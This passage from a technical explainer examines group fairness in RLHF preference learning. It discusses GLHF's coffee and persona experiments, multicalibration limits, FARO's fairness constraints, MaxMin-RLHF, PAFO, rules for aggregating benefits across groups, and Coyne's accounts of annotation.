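Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and treated them as utilities. The respondents had not compared pairs of coffees, so the researchers generated one comparison per person, choosing the higher-rated coffee as the winner and breaking ties at random.

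They used 3,369 respondents and six groups: everyone, people aged 45 and over, women, people with little coffee expertise, people with children, and people who worked from home. In each run, they trained on nine tenths of the respondents and measured welfare on the rest. Each lottery had to stay within a KL divergence of 0.5 from equal probabilities, so it could not give any coffee a probability above about 73%.

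Their other experiment used no human ratings. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?", two of which were wrong, while playing 16 personas that differed in age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. The experiment used 1,497 artificial respondents, each created by randomly combining ratings from the same persona.

The table shows the distortion in the worst group of each run, averaged over runs.

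| Method | Coffee | Sky answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with six groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| NLHF, one lottery for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Equal probabilities, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

On coffee, the worst-off group got about 78% of its benchmark welfare under NLHF and 93% under GLHF. The difference between the two methods' distortions was 0.20 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.25). GLHF also had the lowest estimated distortion in each of the six groups, and it slightly beat the best fixed lottery for the population as a whole, with a distortion of 0.992.

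An untrained lottery did better for the worst-off coffee group than either method that ignored groups. Those methods raised average welfare but lowered it for several subgroups. Allowing more drift raised NLHF's worst-group distortion but lowered GLHF's, from 1.110 at the smallest limit to 1.072 at the largest. Stronger optimisation for the whole population thus left some groups worse off. GLHF's advantage over the untrained lottery was only 0.04 on coffee. It was much larger on the sky answers, partly because the lottery's equal probabilities gave wrong answers a third of the time.

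Using the current policy to help pick pairs, instead of picking them at random, made less difference than using the groups. It lowered the worst-group distortion from 1.091 to 1.080 on coffee and from 1.099 to 1.070 on the sky answers.

### How much the experiments tell us

The main runs don't test the welfare theorem, because the response with the higher rating always won. This corresponds to an infinite β, which makes D infinite, so the theorem gives no guarantee. In additional runs with β = 4, the worst-group distortion was 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF on coffee, and 1.06 and 1.32 on the sky answers. So GLHF's advantage over NLHF doesn't depend on noiseless choices, and its distortion was well below the worst-case limit of 2.07. With very noisy choices, at β = 1 and below, a version of GLHF that used random pairs did slightly worse on coffee than no training.

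The choice of groups probably favours GLHF. The researchers had explored the coffee data before they set aside 375 respondents to help choose the groups, and they deliberately included three groups whose preferences ran against those of the population. For the sky answers, they followed a fixed rule, but it selected the four of eight candidate groups that agreed least with the population, plus a more typical one. The reported intervals don't account for these choices. A developer who picked groups without looking at preferences might see a smaller benefit.

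None of the competing methods could use group memberships, so the experiments show that memberships are useful, but not that GLHF is the best way to use them. The five coffee subgroups can overlap in at most 32 ways, so each combination has about 95 training users on average. Running NLHF separately on each combination, perhaps after merging the smallest ones, would have been a feasible and more demanding comparison.

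The distortion figures also depend on giving the lowest rating a utility of zero. Suppose a group's average rating would be 3.4 under its best lottery and 3.0 under the learned policy. On the researchers' scale, these are utilities of 0.6 and 0.5, so the distortion is 1.2. If we divided the ratings by 5 instead, so that the lowest rating had a utility of 0.2, the distortion would be 1.13.

Even with a finite β, the proof gives no useful guarantee for a sample of this size. With six groups, four coffees, about 3,030 training users and a 5% failure probability, the bound on exploitability is about 2.1 for a group with 20% of the population, although exploitability can't exceed 1. For the whole population, the bound is about 0.85. The constants in the proof are probably larger than necessary, and the measured results suggest that GLHF does much better in practice. But a developer would need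 about 970,000 users to get a proved bound of 0.1 for the 20% group.

All of those users would have to judge responses to the same prompt. GLHF learns probabilities for a fixed list of responses, so it can't be applied to a new prompt or to a response outside the list. Brodkey and colleagues acknowledge that a choice among four coffees doesn't test the method on responses as complex as a language model's or on varied prompts.

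## What do these guarantees not promise?

Multicalibration requires a preference model's probabilities to match each group's choices. It doesn't make the model equally accurate for every group or guarantee a minimum benefit to the worst-off group. It also doesn't determine which response to serve when groups disagree, which groups should count, or whether their preferences are the right target.

### Calibrated for two groups, informative for one

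Suppose two groups of raters compare pairs of replies, with the concise reply always first and the detailed one second. Each group favours the concise reply on half of its prompts and the detailed reply on the other half. The decided group chooses the reply it favours 90% of the time, and the divided group does so 55% of the time. The model predicts these rates exactly.

| | Predictions | Correct guesses | Average probability given to the chosen reply | Mean squared error |
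|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided group | 0.9 and 0.1 | 90% | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Divided group | 0.55 and 0.45 | 55% | 0.505 | 0.2475 |

The model is perfectly multicalibrated for both groups, but a chatbot that follows its predictions would please the decided group nine times out of ten and the divided group barely more than half the time.

Raters within a group may disagree because their tastes differ in ways that no recorded feature predicts, or because the model lacks a feature that would separate them, such as whether a rater reads on a phone. Multicalibration over the existing groups can hold in both cases, so it doesn't show whether better data would help.

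### Training for equal accuracy

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, add equality constraints to the training of a reward model. Let c be the probability that the model gives to the response the rater chose. The method, FARO, can impose any one of three constraints:

- **Demographic parity:** the average of c is about the same in every group.
- **Equalised odds:** the average of c is about the same in every group among the pairs the model ranks correctly, and also among the pairs it ranks wrongly.
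- **Counterfactual fairness:** the average of c is about the same in every group among people who share some attribute that may legitimately affect the answer, such as age in teaching.

These names usually mean something else. Demographic parity normally compares average predictions, regardless of outcomes. Here c depends on what the rater chose, so the constraint is close to equal accuracy. The model in the table violates this constraint by 0.82 − 0.505 = 0.315.

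FARO adds a penalty to the cross-entropy loss for each violation and raises the penalty while the violation persists. It compares every group with one reference group to save computation. If all groups are within γ of the reference, any two are within 2γ of each other.

FARO handles intersections by treating each full combination of attributes as a separate group. Three genders and three employment statuses make nine groups, and ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024. With 1,024 groups, comparing the others with the reference group takes 1,023 comparisons instead of the 523,776 needed to compare every pair. Demographic parity across full combinations also covers broader groups, such as all women, because a broader group's average is a weighted average over the combinations it contains.

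A fairness certificate bounds the violation on new data by the tolerance plus an optimisation error and a sampling error. The sampling error is proportional to √(log(1/δ)/n), where n is the size of the smallest group and δ is the failure probability. If the smallest group has 100 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the sampling error is about 0.17 before constants, so the certificate is weak for small intersections of groups. The proof also relies on averaging the model's parameters over training rounds and on convexity, which generally doesn't hold for language models.

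### Does a fair reward give a fair policy?

Choi and colleagues also state that a policy trained on the constrained reward is at least as fair as one trained on the unconstrained reward, up to a small error. In their proof, they observe that larger score gaps produce larger gaps in the policy's probabilities, and conclude that a less unfair reward produces a less unfair policy.

This conclusion depends on how we measure the policy's unfairness. If we recover the scores from the policy's probabilities and apply the constraint to the old pairs, an exactly optimised policy is as fair as its reward. But users may care more about how often they get the reply they prefer.

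Suppose two groups have two prompts each and always prefer one of two replies. The starting policy gives both replies equally often, and β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from that policy, is 0.1.

| Reward model | Probabilities for group 1's preferred replies | Probabilities for group 2's preferred replies | Gap in the reward model's averages | Gap in how often the policy gives the preferred reply |
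|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.95, 0.45 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Unconstrained | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The constrained reward is perfectly fair by FARO's measure, but the policy trained on it treats the groups far less equally. Training makes the policy pick the higher-scoring reply nearly every time, even when the difference in score is small, so which reply scores higher matters more than the average probability.

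Another of the paper's bounds allows the policy's fairness violation to exceed the starting policy's by up to √(2 × KL divergence). Because the violation can't exceed 1, this bound no longer restricts it once the divergence reaches 0.5.

### What the experiments measured

Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, grouping the data by the raters' demographic attributes. They tested the models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Some of the questions give too little information to answer, and a bias score measures how much a model relies on stereotypes.

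| Language model | Original bias | With demographic parity | With equalised odds | With counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Accuracy on these questions fell by at most 1.3 percentage points, and rose by up to 4.4 for Phi-3-Mini. But the "original" column is for the language models themselves, not for an unconstrained reward model trained on PRISM, so some of the improvement may come from training on PRISM rather than from the constraints. BBQ tests for stereotypes about the people a question mentions, so these results don't show that the reward models became equally accurate for different groups of raters, or for their intersections.

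### When calibration and parity conflict

For a calibrated model, the average of c in a group equals the average of

f² + (1 − f)²,

where f is the predicted probability that the first response wins. When the model predicts f, the first response wins a share f of the time and c is then f. Otherwise c is 1 − f. The average is high when predictions are close to 0 or 1, so a calibrated model satisfies FARO's demographic parity only if it is equally informative about every group.

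In the example at the start of this section, no model with the same information can raise the divided group's average above 0.55, even by giving up calibration. Parity would therefore require lowering the decided group's average from 0.82. A model can do this and stay calibrated by making its predictions for the decided group less informative, until they are all 0.55 or 0.45. The chatbot would then please both groups 55% of the time, which makes the decided group worse off without helping the divided group.

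The conflict is mild when groups are about equally predictable. In a test on census records, FARO reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.037 to 0.007. Accuracy rose from 87.7% to 88.9%, and ECE fell from 0.115 to 0.105.

The usual definition of equalised odds conflicts with calibration for another reason. It requires the average prediction to be the same in every group among cases where the first response wins (call this a), and also among cases where it loses (call this b). If a group chooses the first response at rate μ, a calibrated model's average prediction is μ, so

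μa + (1 − μ)b = μ, which gives μ / (1 − μ) = b / (1 − a).

Two groups with the same a and b must therefore have the same μ, unless the model predicts every choice perfectly. Random response order makes μ one half for every group of raters, which removes this conflict but not the one over unequal predictability.

A developer who finds a large gap in accuracy between groups should first check whether more comparisons or better features would improve predictions for the less predictable group. Equalising accuracy without checking this risks the blurring described above.

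### A floor for the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, the 2024 method of Chakraborty and colleagues, trains a policy to

maximise the smallest value, over all groups, of [the group's average reward − β × KL(policy, starting policy)].

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to improve that group's reward.

The method doesn't need group labels. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the model that best predicts her choices, retrains each model on its raters, and repeats. The resulting groups contain raters with similar preferences and don't overlap. In a test where GPT-4 simulated the raters, the algorithm had grouped them all correctly after four rounds.

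Across three such tests, each with two groups, the MaxMin-RLHF policy beat the original model's responses between 54.5% and 60% of the time for every group. A single reward model trained on ten times as many users from one group led to win rates of 45–46% for the other group. But MaxMin-RLHF was trained on users split evenly between the groups, and a single reward model trained on an even split reached 52–54% for the same groups. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points could be noise.

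Group Robust Preference Optimization, also from 2024, trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) describes both methods as optimising the worst-case group loss.

A floor for the worst-off group is only as reliable as the estimate of what that group wants. The table shows the minority's average score in two of Mukherjee and colleagues' SharedRep-RLHF experiments, under policies trained with separate reward models and with shared traits.

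| Minority's share of the data | Film reviews, separate models | Film reviews, shared traits | Maths, separate models | Maths, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

With the true rewards, the scores would have been 0.808 on film reviews and 0.415 on maths. Sharing traits helped on film reviews at every proportion of minority data, but on maths it did worse than separate models once the minority supplied 15% of the data.

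Identifying the worst-off group can also take a lot of data. In one analysis, the number of extra comparisons needed grows roughly as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ measures how clearly the worst-off group differs from the next. Halving Δ therefore requires about 16 times as many extra comparisons.

### How one group can take over

Comparing average rewards across groups requires a common zero point, which preference comparisons don't provide. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores can therefore make another group look worst off without changing any predicted choice. Xiong and Singh handle this by fixing the average of each reward under a known base policy. This is a convention, and a different base policy could change which group receives priority.

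Even with a common zero, a small group with weak or noisy preferences can control the result. Suppose 1% of raters choose reply B over reply A 55% of the time, and everyone else chooses A 90% of the time. If each group's scores for the two replies average zero, A scores +1.10 for the large group and −0.10 for the small one, and B's scores have the opposite signs. If the policy gives A more than half the time, the small group's average reward is negative. If it gives A less than half the time, the large group's is negative. The max-min policy therefore gives each reply half the time, although always giving A would lower the small group's average reward by only 0.10 and raise the large group's by 1.10.

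A lemma by Mukherjee and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In it, the worst-off group is the one whose own ideal policy spreads probability most evenly over responses. Weak preferences and noisy preferences both produce such a policy. The lemma can hold only under some convention that sets the zero point of each group's scores, because adding a constant to one group's scores can change which group is worst off without changing any group's ideal policy.

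Minimising the largest prediction loss causes a similar problem. Suppose the small group instead chooses A 55% of the time, and one rater-blind model must predict both groups. If it predicts 0.55, the average loss is 0.688 for the small group and 0.618 for the large group. Any other prediction raises the small group's loss, so 0.55 minimises the largest loss. The model is then exactly right for the small group, which is 1% of raters, but off by 0.35 for the other 99%, whose average loss could have been 0.325.

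One remedy is to measure regret, which is a group's loss minus its lowest possible loss. Minimising the largest regret gives a prediction of 0.74, which is off by 0.19 for the small group and 0.16 for the large one. GLHF likewise measures each group against its own best fixed lottery. But the developer has to estimate each group's lowest possible loss, and a model fitted to a few comparisons can underestimate it. That overstates the small group's regret, so the small group can dominate again.

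A 55–45 split may also hide two factions with strong, opposing tastes, in which case a floor for the group's average protects neither faction.

### Helping a minority without hurting the majority

*PAFO* aims instead for a Pareto improvement, in which at least one group gains and no group loses. Its majority model and the minority specialists derived from it are personalised by including a user's identifier and past choices in the input. A final model then learns to reproduce the probability that the model for the user's group gives for each pair, while also learning from the actual choices. The method requires group labels only during training.

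The table gives the percentage of pairs each model ranks correctly. Personal-LLM's minority is the 15% of users with the least common preferences. DSP's minority is three types of user, each making up 5% of the population.

| Model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry model | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| Personalised model | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
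| Extra weight on the minority | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| Minority specialist | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

PAFO improved on the personalised model for both groups in both datasets, but most of the minority's gain over the ordinary model came from personalisation. On DSP, personalisation raised the minority's accuracy by 38 points, and PAFO added another 5. The ordinary model ranked fewer than a third of the DSP minority's pairs correctly, which is much worse than chance. We would expect this when a model has no information about the user and follows a majority with opposite tastes.

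A Pareto improvement also doesn't guarantee a minimum level of accuracy. On Personal-LLM, the minority's accuracy was still 16 points below the majority's and 12 points below the specialist's. All four numbers in the PAFO row could be lower, and the result would still be a Pareto improvement if none fell below the baseline and at least one exceeded it.

### Choosing one response for everyone

Even perfect predictions for every group don't determine which response to serve when all users must receive the same one, as with a public summary or a default setting. Suppose we know how much each group would benefit from each of three replies, on a scale from 0 to 1.

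| Reply | Benefit to a group of 70% | Benefit to a group of 30% | Average over people | Weighted geometric mean | Lowest benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

The highest average selects A, the highest geometric mean selects B, and the highest minimum selects C. Xiong and Singh work with a formula that includes all three:

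(sum over i of αᵢ × rᵢᵖ)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1,

where αᵢ is the weight of component i and rᵢ is its reward. The formula gives the ordinary average at p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and approaches the minimum as p goes to minus infinity. The choice of p therefore determines how much priority goes to whoever has least.

In Xiong and Singh's paper, the components are mainly objectives such as safety and helpfulness, which groups may weigh differently. The paper offers two goals for combining groups. Under "consensus", each group sets a minimum requirement, and the algorithm searches for a policy that comes as close as possible to meeting them all. The other goal is to minimise a combined measure of the groups' shortfalls. If the larger group in our example required 0.6 and the smaller one 0.3, only reply B would satisfy both. If they required 0.8 and 0.4, none of the three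 replies would.

These rules and some common alternatives have different strengths:

| Rule | Result | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | A | Counts each person's benefit equally | Many people's gains can outweigh a few people's heavy losses |
| Highest geometric mean | B | Gives more weight to gains for those who have little | The result depends on where the scale's zero lies |
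| Highest minimum | C | Does the most for the worst-off group | A tiny gain for that group outweighs any loss to others |
| Smallest maximum regret | B | Judges each group against its own best option | Adding a reply that nobody selects can change the result |
| Majority vote | A | Requires only choices, not benefits | The same minority may lose every time |
| Lottery by group size | A 70% of the time, C 30% | Every group sometimes gets its favourite | Never gives B, which both groups find tolerable |

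The developer can avoid some of these conflicts if different users can receive different responses. Pairwise calibration suits the lottery because an ensemble that matches the raters' split can also supply the probabilities.

When groups overlap, the aggregate also depends on which groups are listed. If we average over "women", "people over 65" and "everyone", a woman over 65 counts three times and a young man once. Adding a group can lower the minimum across groups even if what people receive doesn't change. Averaging over individuals avoids both effects but gives small groups no special protection.

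### Who chooses the groups?

Someone has to decide which groups a guarantee covers. Adding large groups takes little extra data, so most of the hard decisions concern small groups. Setting a minimum group mass of 1% is one of these decisions, because it excludes every group smaller than that.

A developer may want to define the groups by attributes that discrimination law protects, but that list may leave out the groups whose tastes differ most. If she picks the groups herself, she could choose ones on which her model happens to do well. Fixing and publishing the list before the audit would make this harder. She could also ask affected people which groups to include, or let an outside body decide.

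*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes two precedents for this kind of choice. In jury learning, the practitioner decides which people or groups should determine a classifier's prediction, and in what proportions. In collective constitutional AI, a representative outside body chooses the principles that a language model uses to judge responses. Such a body could also choose a group family, but its members would need to understand what including a group does and doesn't guarantee.

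Choi and colleagues require the developer to divide attributes into "sensitive" ones, which should not influence the outcome, and "unrestricted" ones, which may. They suggest that teaching may reasonably vary with a pupil's age but not with gender. This division makes the developer's choice explicit, but excluding sensitive attributes can conflict with multicalibration. If men and women rate the same replies differently, a model has to use gender, or something that reveals it, to predict both groups' ratings correctly.

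Using demographics to predict preferences can also lead to stereotyping when a policy acts on the predictions. Suppose 60% of women over 65 prefer a simpler explanation. As in the earlier pooling example, a policy trained on their group's scores with β = 0.1 would give them the simpler explanation 98% of the time. Although the 60% prediction is accurate, the policy would almost always give the other 40% the explanation they like less, because of their age and gender.

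The developer can reduce this risk by using demographics to audit the model but not to choose its responses. Where responses should differ, she can ask users what they want, because a stated wish for short answers is better evidence of a person's preference than their age. She can also learn from users' own choices and let them change the setting.

Narrowly defined groups also threaten privacy. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations, so a dataset with 1,500 raters has only about 1.5 raters per combination on average, and many combinations would in effect identify a person. To personalise responses, the developer also needs information about every user, such as the identifier and history that PAFO uses. Choi and colleagues discuss, among other options, having a language model infer attributes from the prompt. This avoids a questionnaire, but users may not know what the system has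 inferred about them.

### When raters' preferences are the wrong target

Suppose 70% of a group prefer a reply that recommends antibiotics for a cold, even though antibiotics don't work against the viruses that cause colds. A multicalibrated preference model should still predict 0.7 for this group, because that is how its members choose. But a policy trained on that prediction in the same way as before would almost always give them the false advice.

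Whether the rate of 0.7 is the right target depends on why the developer asked these people. Coyne distinguishes three accounts of what annotation is for, one of which, the evidence account, has two versions. The last column of the table applies them to multicalibration.

| Account | What a rater's choice is | Should the reward match each group's rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | A stand-in for the designers' own judgement | No, the target is what the designers would choose |
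| Evidence about facts | Evidence about what is true | No, the target is the correct answer |
| Evidence about preferences | A sample of what a community thinks or wants | Yes |
| Authority | A vote by a representative of the public | Not necessarily, because votes need a fair rule for combining them |

Coyne's example of extension is OpenAI's InstructGPT project. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened candidates partly by whether the candidates agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Under the extension account, if a group of raters systematically disagrees with the designers, the designers may need to give clearer instructions, but they have no reason to reproduce the disagreement. Coyne thinks the early Anthropic data fits the evidence account better, because the researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless"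 for themselves.

Raters' groups can still matter when the target is a fact. Coyne argues from standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they know, that outsiders may not foresee how a response would harm a group. If so, a wide range of raters helps to find harms, even if the pool isn't proportional to the population. But to learn a community's preferences, the developer normally needs a representative sample, or one weighted to be representative.

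The authority account is more demanding. Coyne argues that raters could have authority only as a random or otherwise representative group, and that the developer probably has to consent to be bound by their judgements. Paid volunteers from an online platform aren't obviously representative, and a developer who can overrule them hasn't consented to be bound. Even if both conditions hold, Coyne says the raters' verdict about harmfulness must still be a reasonable one. He treats majority rule as a natural starting point for combining their votes, but notes that some philosophers reject it and that minorities may deserve extra weight.

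He warns developers against claiming that raters made a decision that the developers still control. A company could do this by presenting a multicalibration audit as proof that users had shaped the policy. The audit measures how well the model predicts raters' choices, but the company still decides how to use the predictions.

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the right account for each. For the reply about antibiotics, a developer could ask doctors whether the advice is correct, and ask ordinary users which of two correct explanations they find clearer. Multicalibration across groups of raters would then apply to the clarity question, where a difference between groups is not a mistake.
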